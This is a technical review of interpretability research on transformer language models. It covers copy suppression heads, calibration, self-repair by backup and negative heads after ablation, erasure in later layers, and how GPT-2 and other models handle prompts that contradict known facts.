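Entropy neurons seem to suppress copying, but only slightly. Shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which token ranks first, so the changes in the top token probably come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens. These effects are much weaker than suppression by a head that directly lowers the copied word's logit.

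Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered questions with a word or a sentence, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights. This comparison doesn't cover how active the neurons are on real text, so post-training could still change how much the model uses them. Neither study examined copy suppression.

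Other researchers have looked for calibration across whole models. They often measure it with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and N is the total. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked this error through the layers of Microsoft's Phi-2 on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy levelled off around layer 26. The error rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell again by layer 31, so the last layers corrected the model's confidence after it had mostly settled on its answers. L10H7 also acts late and on predictions that earlier layers have already made. The answer letters appear in the prompt, so copy suppression could contribute to the correction in Phi-2, but Joshi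 and colleagues didn't trace the correction to particular heads.

The results of two studies seem to conflict on how concentrated calibration is in a few heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained small networks to predict DeepSeek-7B-Chat's errors from the output of each of its 960 heads. No head explained more than 8.5% of the variance, and it took 526 heads to capture 80% of the total signal. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) improved calibration in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B by switching off only about six to eight heads, and accuracy stayed about the same.

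These results are compatible because a head can change a model's confidence without containing much information about whether the answer is right. L10H7 could reduce overconfidence by suppressing every strongly predicted copy, including correct ones.

Ren and colleagues looked for heads that are closer to the opposite of negative heads. They learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every head, separately for confident errors and confident correct answers, using the model's own answers as the target. They then switched off heads that supported the confident errors, along with some that the correct answers didn't need. They ranked heads higher if their gates stayed open. A head that mainly makes the model's chosen answer less likely should have its gate closed, so this method would probably miss it.

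## Why removing the name mover heads does little damage

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once to check that they hadn't missed any heads of the same kind. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, although removing these heads should have eliminated most of the model's preference for "Mary".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads and got a somewhat larger loss, 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the eight backup heads along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so the backup heads matter far more once the name movers are gone.

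### How a negative head can repair damage

In the earlier example, the logit for "Mary" is 3.3 higher than the logit for "John", with +3.0 from a copying head, −1.2 from a later head that suppresses "Mary", and +1.5 from everything else. If nothing else changed, removing the copying head would leave a logit difference of 0.3. But if the later head was suppressing "Mary" mostly because the copying head had predicted it, its contribution might shrink from −1.2 to −0.2, leaving a logit difference of 1.3. Self-repair is the difference between this 1.3 and the expected 0.3, or 1.0.

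Direct logit attribution gives the copying head +3.0, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 2.0. Both numbers are correct because the head has a direct effect of 3.0 and an indirect effect of −1.0 from the suppression that its prediction triggers.

If the later head merely stops suppressing, it restores at most the 1.2 it was subtracting, which brings the logit difference to no more than 1.5. For the model to lose only 5% of its original 3.3, self-repair would have to restore about 2.8. So some other component must start contributing to "Mary", or the later head's own contribution must become positive.

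### What changed after the knockout

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching after removing the name mover heads. The negative head L11H10 lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other negative head, L10H7, now raised it. Several heads that had contributed only slightly to the correct answer became the main contributors. The eight backup heads are those that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit.

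The name suggests eight spare copies of the name movers, but before the knockout the eight heads behaved in different ways:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attended and wrote much like name movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attended equally to both names and copied both.
- L11H2 attended more to the first "John" and mostly copied that.
- L9H7 attended to the second "John" and wrote against it, so it helped "Mary" by suppression.

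Two of these heads, L9H0 and L9H7, can't be responding to the knockout. Both are in layer 9, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can read the output of L9H6 or L9H9. The third name mover, L10H0, is in a later layer. The outputs of L9H0 and L9H7 therefore stay the same, and their measured effect can change only through the MLPs that follow or the final normalisation. The two heads are on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect after the knockout, not by how much they changed.

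### Two responses to a missing prediction

According to McDougall and colleagues, the heads that respond to removing the name movers raise the logit difference through two opposite mechanisms. Negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" when they attend to it, and they attend to it less once the name movers are gone, so they suppress it less. Backup heads raise the logit of "Mary" when they attend to it, and they attend to it more after the removal, so they copy it more.

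To divide up the credit, they measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal, x, and after it, y. The share of self-repair due to component c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all components downstream of the name movers. Here is the calculation for an invented version of the toy model, in which a backup head helps as well:

| Later component | Before (x) | After (y) | Change | Share |
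|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 | 70% |
| All others | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −20% |
| Total | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 100% |

By this formula, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of self-repair in the IOI task. This is a share of the net change, so components that make the damage worse have negative shares, which inflates the other components' shares. For example, the negative head in the table has a 50% share, although it contributes only 42% of the helpful change.

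It's also unclear which heads McDougall and colleagues ablated to get the 39%. According to their text, they ablated all three name movers, but according to the plot's caption, only the two in layer 9. The plot labels L10H0 among the responding heads, which fits the caption. If the caption is right, the total includes L10H0's own response, and the 39% comes from a milder intervention than the one that caused the 5% drop.

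### Do the negative heads depend on the name movers?

The 39% is evidence about copy suppression only if the negative heads suppress "Mary" less because the name movers have stopped predicting it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with what the name movers write on a sentence about three other people. L10H7's attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to the first "John" by 0.08 on average, and L11H10's by 0.0006.

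A head that attends equally to both names, and lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, adds almost nothing to the logit difference. L11H10's bias towards suppressing "Mary" therefore seems to come entirely from the name movers. L10H7 keeps a small bias of its own, so the paper's claim that the name movers "entirely" control both heads is slightly too strong. This experiment also doesn't explain why L10H7 began to promote "Mary" in the original knockout, which was broader and also changed what L10H7 receives from the name movers through other components.

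The weights support the same account, and extend it to the backup heads. Suppose a name mover attends to "Mary", whose effective embedding (the first MLP layer's output for that token) is e_Mary. The name mover writes W_OV · e_Mary into the residual stream. A later head can use this as part of its query, a connection called query composition. The attention score that it then gives to a name j is

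(W_OV · e_Mary)ᵀ · W_QK · e_j

where W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head. McDougall and colleagues computed this for every pair among 141 names in GPT-2's vocabulary. They then ranked the scores to see where the copied name came. A rank of 1 means that the later head attends most to the name that the name mover has just copied, and 141 means that it avoids that name more than any other. If the two heads were unrelated, the median rank should be around 71.

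| Later head | Role in the IOI circuit | Median rank of the copied name, over the earlier name movers |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1 |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138–139 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136–138 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 114–134 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 86–128 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 39–116 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 112–140 |
| L11H6 | None | 131–138 |

The result for the negative heads is very clear. For the backup heads it is mixed. Three are very strong cases, but L11H9 avoids names copied by some name movers and not others. L10H0 also tends to avoid names that the layer 9 name movers have copied, so it is partly a backup head itself. L11H6 looks like a backup head by this measure, although it isn't one of the eight. A head's weights can show how it would react to a copied name, but it must also copy names itself to work as a backup.

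### The two negative heads make up for each other

Self-repair also reduces the effect of removing a head that suppresses the correct answer. L10H7 normally weakens a prediction before L11H10 responds to it, so without L10H7, L11H10 attends to "Mary" more and suppresses it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues say that L11H10 often backs up L10H7 in this way.

Wang and colleagues' tests of their 26-head circuit fit this description. Restoring the two negative heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 1.74, but restoring both together lowered it by only 1 to 1.5.

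Because of this interaction, McDougall and colleagues changed L10H7's output along with the name movers' in some of their later experiments. Otherwise L10H7's response would have altered the input to L11H10 and confused the result.

### What the later heads respond to

The negative heads respond only partly to the name movers' prediction, which is the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding vector of "Mary", and most backup heads hardly respond to it. McDougall and colleagues took the outputs of the name movers and L10H7 and either removed the part along the correct name's unembedding vector or kept only that part. They fed the result into the queries of the later heads and kept the normalisation fixed. Removing the prediction barely changed what most backup heads contributed. Adding extra copies of L9H9's prediction to the queries draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary",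 but it didn't reliably make the backup heads attend to "Mary" less.

So the backup heads react to something else that the name movers write, which nobody has identified. The 39% is the share of self-repair that comes from the negative heads, which do depend on the name movers. But the experiments don't show that all of this share comes from the negative heads detecting a weaker prediction of "Mary".

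*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a newer study, separates backup heads from copy suppression heads in a different model, Pythia-410M. It removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch the answer from earlier in the text, one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and copy suppression weakened until it had almost disappeared at the tenth. In another experiment, the paper cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy suppression heads' contributions still rose, as expected if those heads read the retrieval heads' output directly and suppress less without it. The backup heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly. In this model, then, losing direct input from the retrieval heads is not enough to make the backup heads contribute more. They may respond to the removal through components in between.

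A head that writes less strongly against the correct name after the name movers are removed is not always a copy suppression head. McDougall and colleagues found a head that responded this way in one of the GPT-2 small models trained at Stanford. With the name movers intact, however, it attended equally to "Mary" and to the second "John", whereas L10H7 and L11H10 favour "Mary".

### Switching on or easing off

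A backup head might lie idle until the name movers fail, or it might be responding to them all along. Complete removal can't distinguish the two, because it tests the response at a single point. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the signal. Their dose λ is 1 in the ordinary run. It is 0 when the altered component favours neither answer, and −1 when it carries the signal for the opposite answer. If a later head responds in proportion, its contribution follows a straight line,

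E(λ) = a + γλ

with a and γ fixed for each head. A head that switches on would instead stay flat as the signal weakens, and then rise.

In the invented table, the negative head contributes −1.2 at full signal and −0.2 with the signal gone, which fits a = −0.2 and γ = −1.0. For the backup head, the fit is a = 1.6 and γ = −1.4. Both slopes are negative, so each head's contribution rises as the copying head's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

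In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The circuit has only two negative heads, so at least five of the seven are not negative heads. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar pattern in neurons and other small components of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components downstream of the altered ones, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. They chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

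They conclude that self-repair happens because heads that already opposed the answer before the ablation oppose it less afterwards. This describes negative heads well, but it is a weaker fit for the backup head in the table, which slightly favours "Mary" even in the ordinary run, despite its negative slope. In both cases the straight line is evidence against a switch, but a head can produce such a line without having opposed the answer.

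### The dropout guess

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. A model trained this way can't rely on any single component, so it might learn backup components.

Self-repair does not require dropout, since McGrath and colleagues found it in language models trained without any. In the comments on Nanda's walkthrough of the IOI paper, one of the paper's co-authors describes a test on GPT-Neo, which, as far as the commenters recall, was also trained without dropout. On repeated random tokens, four heads in layer 6 have the attention pattern of induction heads. Removing L6H1 raises the loss, while removing the other three lowers it. But once L6H1 is gone, removing the other three raises the loss, so those heads are now useful.

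All four heads are in the same layer, so the other three can't themselves be reacting to the loss of L6H1. The author guesses that later parts of the model use those three heads' outputs differently. He has the impression that compensation still happens without dropout, but less. McDougall and colleagues likewise found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

The weaker effects are consistent with dropout strengthening self-repair, but these comparisons can't settle whether it does, because the models differ in other ways. For example, the Pythia models use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, while GPT-2 uses one for both. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

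The guess also isn't needed to explain the negative heads' share of self-repair. L10H7 lowers the average loss on ordinary text by suppressing bad copies. Such a head will stop suppressing when there is nothing to suppress, whether or not training rewarded the model for working despite damage. The backup heads' share of self-repair still lacks an explanation.

### What this does to importance scores

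Researchers often rank components by how much ablating each one changes the output. In the IOI task, this method can make the name movers look dispensable as a group, although they are the main source of "Mary" in the intact model. Wang and colleagues detected their importance by using path patching, which held the other heads at their original outputs and so prevented later heads from compensating.

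Ranking heads by ablation also misses the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup head can get the same score as an irrelevant head under any method that uses only the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations. They also tested how well several methods find the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, measured by the probability that a method ranks a backup head above some other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.67.

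Their own score for a head u, given a removed set S, is the growth in the effect of ablating u:

score(u) = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S present

The result was 0.94 when S was the set of name movers. It fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead used other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. When the researchers held the heads selected using the score at their original outputs, removing the name movers sharply reduced the logit difference.

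The score is designed to find backups, so it should rank negative heads low, even though they contribute to self-repair. In the toy model, ablating the negative head changes the logit difference by 1.2 when the copying head is present but by only 0.2 when the copying head has been removed, so the negative head's score is negative. Ablating the negative head alone has the opposite problem, because it shows a large effect that mostly depends on the copying head working.

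On general text, self-repair is incomplete and varies a lot between prompts, so researchers can't correct ablation scores by a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda trace part of the self-repair to the final normalisation and to MLP neurons.

The ablation method also matters because it determines how much signal the later components lose. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a prompt whose answer is "true" and −5 on the matching "false" prompt. Setting it to zero removes exactly the difference between the two, which is a dose of 0 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. If the values are instead 5 and 3, the neutral point is 4, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4. This is far past the value for the opposite answer, in a range where they found that the response is no longer linear. Two neurons with equally useful signals could therefore get very different importance scores, and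 appear to cause very different amounts of self-repair, just because one has a higher average value.

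## Erasure, where a later part cancels an earlier one

L10H7 lowers " love" because the model is about to repeat " love". A later component can also get a negative attribution because it removes a vector that an earlier component wrote, whether or not that vector predicts any particular word. Researchers call this erasure. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that erasure frees up space in the residual stream by clearing out vectors that later layers don't need. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the total across the heads and neurons that share it.

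### A head whose output other heads remove

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers of eight heads. They tracked each component's output through the model with a measure they call the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

If b is a component's output and a is the residual stream at a later point, the ratio (a·b)/(b·b) is the share of b that remains. For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and the stream later contains (0.2, 5), the ratio is 0.4/4, so 10% of the head's output remains. The 5 doesn't affect the ratio because it is perpendicular to the head's output. If a is instead the output of a later component, a ratio of −1 means that the later component cancels b completely.

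Over 300 samples of training text, the output of head L0H2 stayed almost fully present until the end of layer 1, then fell to a ratio of 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those heads, numbers 2 to 7, consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.91, and the middle half of the values ran from −1.13 to −0.70, so they sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

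To test whether these heads write the same vector whatever L0H2 does, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the six heads' OV circuits and left the heads' attention patterns unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the heads' individual ratios went close to zero. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the OV circuits receiving L0H2's output. L0H2's output still shrank after layer 2, so later components probably erase it too.

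### Attributions that cancel

Direct logit attribution projects L0H2's output onto the unembedding vectors as if all of it reached the end of the model. Janiak and colleagues measured the resulting error on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 samples of text. The attributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's attribution. This needn't match the 91% above, which measures removal along L0H2's own output rather than along the difference between two unembedding vectors.

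The researchers then looked for prompts on which attribution would be most misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that made it the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
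| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition, ending in "def" | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, attribution suggests that L0H2 helps the top prediction. But when the researchers replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts, the attribution hardly changed, so L0H2 can't have used the cupboard to choose " bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts.

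This test shows that L0H2's output doesn't depend on the prompt, but not that later heads erase its contribution. A head that always wrote the same vector could still raise " bottom" by a fixed amount in every text. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the opposing attributions. The researchers picked the four prompts to make attribution go wrong, so these prompts also can't show how often it does.

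Erasing heads could easily be mistaken for negative heads. On the cupboard prompt, the six heads in layer 2 would tend to get a negative attribution for " bottom" over " top", as if they were suppressing the correct answer. The sign would flip if the correct answer were " top", so Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. L10H7 doesn't have this problem in the IOI task because it lowers whichever name it attends to.

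### MLP layers that lower the top prediction

McGrath and colleagues found negative effects in the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops just before his sport. At the last token, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. They projected every layer's output onto the unembedding vector of the model's top prediction, before and after the replacement.

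For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though later layers also lost an input. One reason is that a later attention layer often increased its own direct effect, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was ablated. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. The other reason is that the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less.

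McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. This total was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, and in the middle of the model it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The fit was best for layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from other attention layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

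These MLPs aren't doing copy suppression. "Baseball" isn't in the prompt, and an MLP layer can't attend to earlier tokens anyway.

The paper uses a toy model to show why ablation alone can't distinguish erasure from a backup. An early component writes x, and a later component adds f to it. With x = 3, the two cases look like this:

| | f normally | Output normally | f without x | Output without x |
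|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases the early component has a direct effect of 3, and removing it changes nothing. The cases differ in what the later component does before the removal, so McGrath and colleagues also measured direct effects in the intact model.

The paper calls the MLPs' behaviour erasure, but it measures that behaviour along only one token's unembedding vector. The MLPs might be removing what the attention layers wrote, or they might be lowering the logit of whichever token has the highest one, perhaps to correct overconfidence. The paper leaves open whether this second process, "recalibration", is what happens.

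Late MLPs can also oppose correct answers in newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B count characters. Earlier layers contained the right count, but later layers increasingly favoured wrong ones. In at least one of the models, the final MLP layer caused nearly all of this shift and removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. The paper's measure also rises when a wrong answer becomes more likely, so this is only weak evidence of erasure.

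### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda extended this work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate a head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect.

For a negative head, self-repair should also be negative. If a head has a direct effect of −1.2 on the correct token, removing it makes ΔDE +1.2. If the logit then rises by only 0.7, self-repair is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, because later components have restored some of the suppression, as L11H10 does when L10H7 is removed. When the removed head was helpful, a negative value instead means that later components now work less well, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

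Researchers resample-ablated heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it rarely restored the whole effect and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. In Pythia-410M, head L20H14 has large direct effects on some tokens, but these showed no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. The 70% figure from Chinchilla therefore shouldn't be applied to other models or texts.

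Their averages also give little information about negative heads. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where it raised the correct answer most, which leaves out the cases where a head suppresses the correct answer.

### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or neuron. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream's size from ρ to ρ′, the final division by that size makes every existing logit larger. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this division, Rushing and Nanda derive

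Δlogit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) · logit + (ρ/ρ′) · ΔDE

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes ρ/ρ′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, so a 2% change in size makes up for more than a third of the head's effect.

Ablating a head that strongly predicts the right token usually shrinks the stream, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia-160M, ρ/ρ′ was above 1 on 91% of the sampled tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head that writes against the rest of the stream should instead make the stream longer, which shrinks the existing logits and can produce negative self-repair without any other component responding.

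Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but the figure is rough. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because a few extreme values otherwise dominated the average. They note that the result could also mean that normalisation repairs more than the entire direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

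In 2026, three papers found a smaller role for normalisation:

- *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL in the IOI task. Later parts of the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from backup responses and 0.32 from weaker copy suppression. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.
- Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, and the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.
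- Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation.

These results are consistent with the 30% figure. Rushing and Nanda chose tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, so removing the head should shrink the residual stream most there. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron's value towards its value for the opposite answer, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

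*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed LayerNorm's division from all four sizes of GPT-2 by fine-tuning, which raised the largest model's loss by about 0.03. These models allow a cleaner test, because any self-repair in them must come from heads or MLPs.

### Neurons that stop erasing

When an erasing component's target is removed, the component erases less. Rushing and Nanda call the resulting repair anti-erasure. The negative heads in the IOI task repair damage similarly, by suppressing "Mary" less.

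Rushing and Nanda found anti-erasure in individual neurons. When they ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most for the ablation usually had a negative direct effect beforehand, and that effect then moved towards zero. The layer as a whole mostly helped the correct token, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden these neurons.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect in over 40% of the sampled cases. The neurons responsible vary between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and some reducing it, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's total repair. In Llama-7B, only the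 top neuron was typically an erasing one, so anti-erasure explains less of the repair there.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backup heads might exist. Each layer may revise a draft of the final prediction, and a signal that a name needs copying may stay in the residual stream until some head has copied it. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied names too. But induction heads don't seem to have backups, so this explanation can't apply to every task.

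### Less repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compared six Pythia models after removing from each a set of heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the removed heads had contributed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12 logits.

This is partly because the smaller model has more suppression to release. Its two copy suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by 1.1, compared with 0.2 for two such heads in the largest model. The paper counts only two copy suppression heads at every size, so it would count some released suppression as a backup response if larger models spread suppression over more heads, as McDougall and colleagues suspect. That would change the split between released suppression and backup, but not the decline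 in total repair.

### Layers that reverse their neighbours

Erasure also seems to be common in newer models during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models. If two contributions are equally long, this means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. This erasure is much weaker than that of L0H2, but it happens several times on nearly every token. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern.

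MLPs do most of the reversing, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. A vector that the next layer removes can be useful to only one layer, so freeing up space doesn't explain the reversals very well. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They haven't tested this explanation directly.

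### Telling erasure from copy suppression

An erasing component and a copy suppression head can have the same direct effect on a token. Suppose a copying head writes a vector with a length of 3 along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and 4 in a perpendicular direction:

| Later component | Along "Mary" | In the perpendicular direction | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression head | −2.7 | 0 | −0.32 |
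| Erasing component | −2.7 | −3.6 | −0.90 |

Attribution gives both the same negative value for "Mary". Three tests can help to separate them.

A copy suppression head has to attend to the token it lowers, but an erasing head may not need to attend anywhere in particular. L0H2's steady attributions suggest that it writes much the same vector at every position. If so, the heads in layer 2 would read that vector wherever they attended, because attention weights sum to one.

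Removing the earlier component should change the later component's output in both copy suppression and erasure, so this test can't separate them by itself. It does rule out cases where a third component drives both the writing and the lowering, which Rushing and Nanda don't count as erasure. For attention heads, changing one input at a time is more informative. Copy suppression depends on the query, since the prediction of "Mary" determines where the head attends. The erasure of L0H2's output depends on the value input, which Janiak and colleagues cut while leaving attention unchanged. Cutting the name movers' output from L10H7's value input should have little effect, because they write their prediction at the end of the sentence and L10H7 reads from the earlier "Mary".

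How later layers respond also depends on how much an earlier layer's contribution is changed. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution between zero and double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. A component that only erases should write nothing once its target is gone, but when they removed the contribution entirely, some layers began to write in its direction, so they were partly replacing it as well. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

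A later component can lower the logit of one token or cancel everything an earlier component wrote. The projection ratio shows that L0H2's output almost disappears, while L10H7 mainly lowers the logits of the attended token and related forms. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda measured effects on a single token's logit, so their results fit either description.

Patrawala and colleagues looked at all directions by approximating the next layer's response as linear. Among the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output, they found one group that the next layer cancelled almost completely and another that it strengthened by about half, so erasure can be selective. A component that removed only the part of a vector that favours "Mary" would produce the same result on this test as copy suppression, and we could distinguish the two only by examining the component's attention and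 inputs.

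## Prompts that contradict a known fact

When a prompt states "iPhone was developed by Google" and then repeats "iPhone was developed by", a model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or answer "Apple" from its training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested which answer GPT-2 small tends to give. They found that attention heads L10H7 and L11H10, which work against the correct name in the IOI task, promote the true answer on these prompts.

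### The "Redefine" test

Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each statement a true and a false completion. Each prompt consisted of "Redefine:", the false statement, and the same statement without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They made 10,000 prompts from facts that GPT-2 small was supposed to complete correctly on its own. With the false statement in front, the model ranked the false word above the true one about 96% of the time.

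They then used direct logit attribution to measure how much each head contributed to the difference between the two words' logits. The heads that contributed most towards the false word were L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. The first three are name movers in the IOI circuit and the fourth is a backup head, so mostly the same heads do the copying in both tasks. L10H7 and L11H10 contributed most towards the true word, with 33% and 37% of the total contribution in that direction.

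All these heads attend mainly to the false word. L10H7 gives it a logit of −1.13 and L11H10 gives it −1.05, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Neither head promotes the true word, which gets a lower logit from them than the average for their layers. As in the IOI task, they attend to a word the model is about to copy and lower its logit. Here that word is the wrong answer, so lowering its logit helps the model answer correctly.

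### Removing and strengthening the heads

When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The drop confirms the attribution result that the heads favor the true answer, but it also means that their normal suppression decides the answer in only about 3.5% of prompts.

To strengthen the heads, the researchers multiplied a single attention weight in each, the one from the last token to the false word:

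A_ij ← α · A_ij

They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total rose above one. With α = 5, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

If the two heads in GPT-2 small wrote five times as much and nothing else changed, they would lower the false word's logit by about another 8.7. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because L11H10 attends less to a word that L10H7 has already suppressed.

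Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and counted the true answers at each strength:

| Scaling factor α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

At α = 100 the model mostly outputs neither word. At α = 0 the heads ignore the false word but otherwise work normally, and the result is the same 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues reported for ablation. Either the original ablation was the same operation, or nearly all of the heads' effect on the answer comes from the false word. As a control, Campregher and colleagues scaled random heads in the same layers, and the model still mostly repeated the false word with α up to 10.

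### A smaller gain in Pythia-1.4B

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had already run a similar test with capital cities. Each prompt stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. Pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time.

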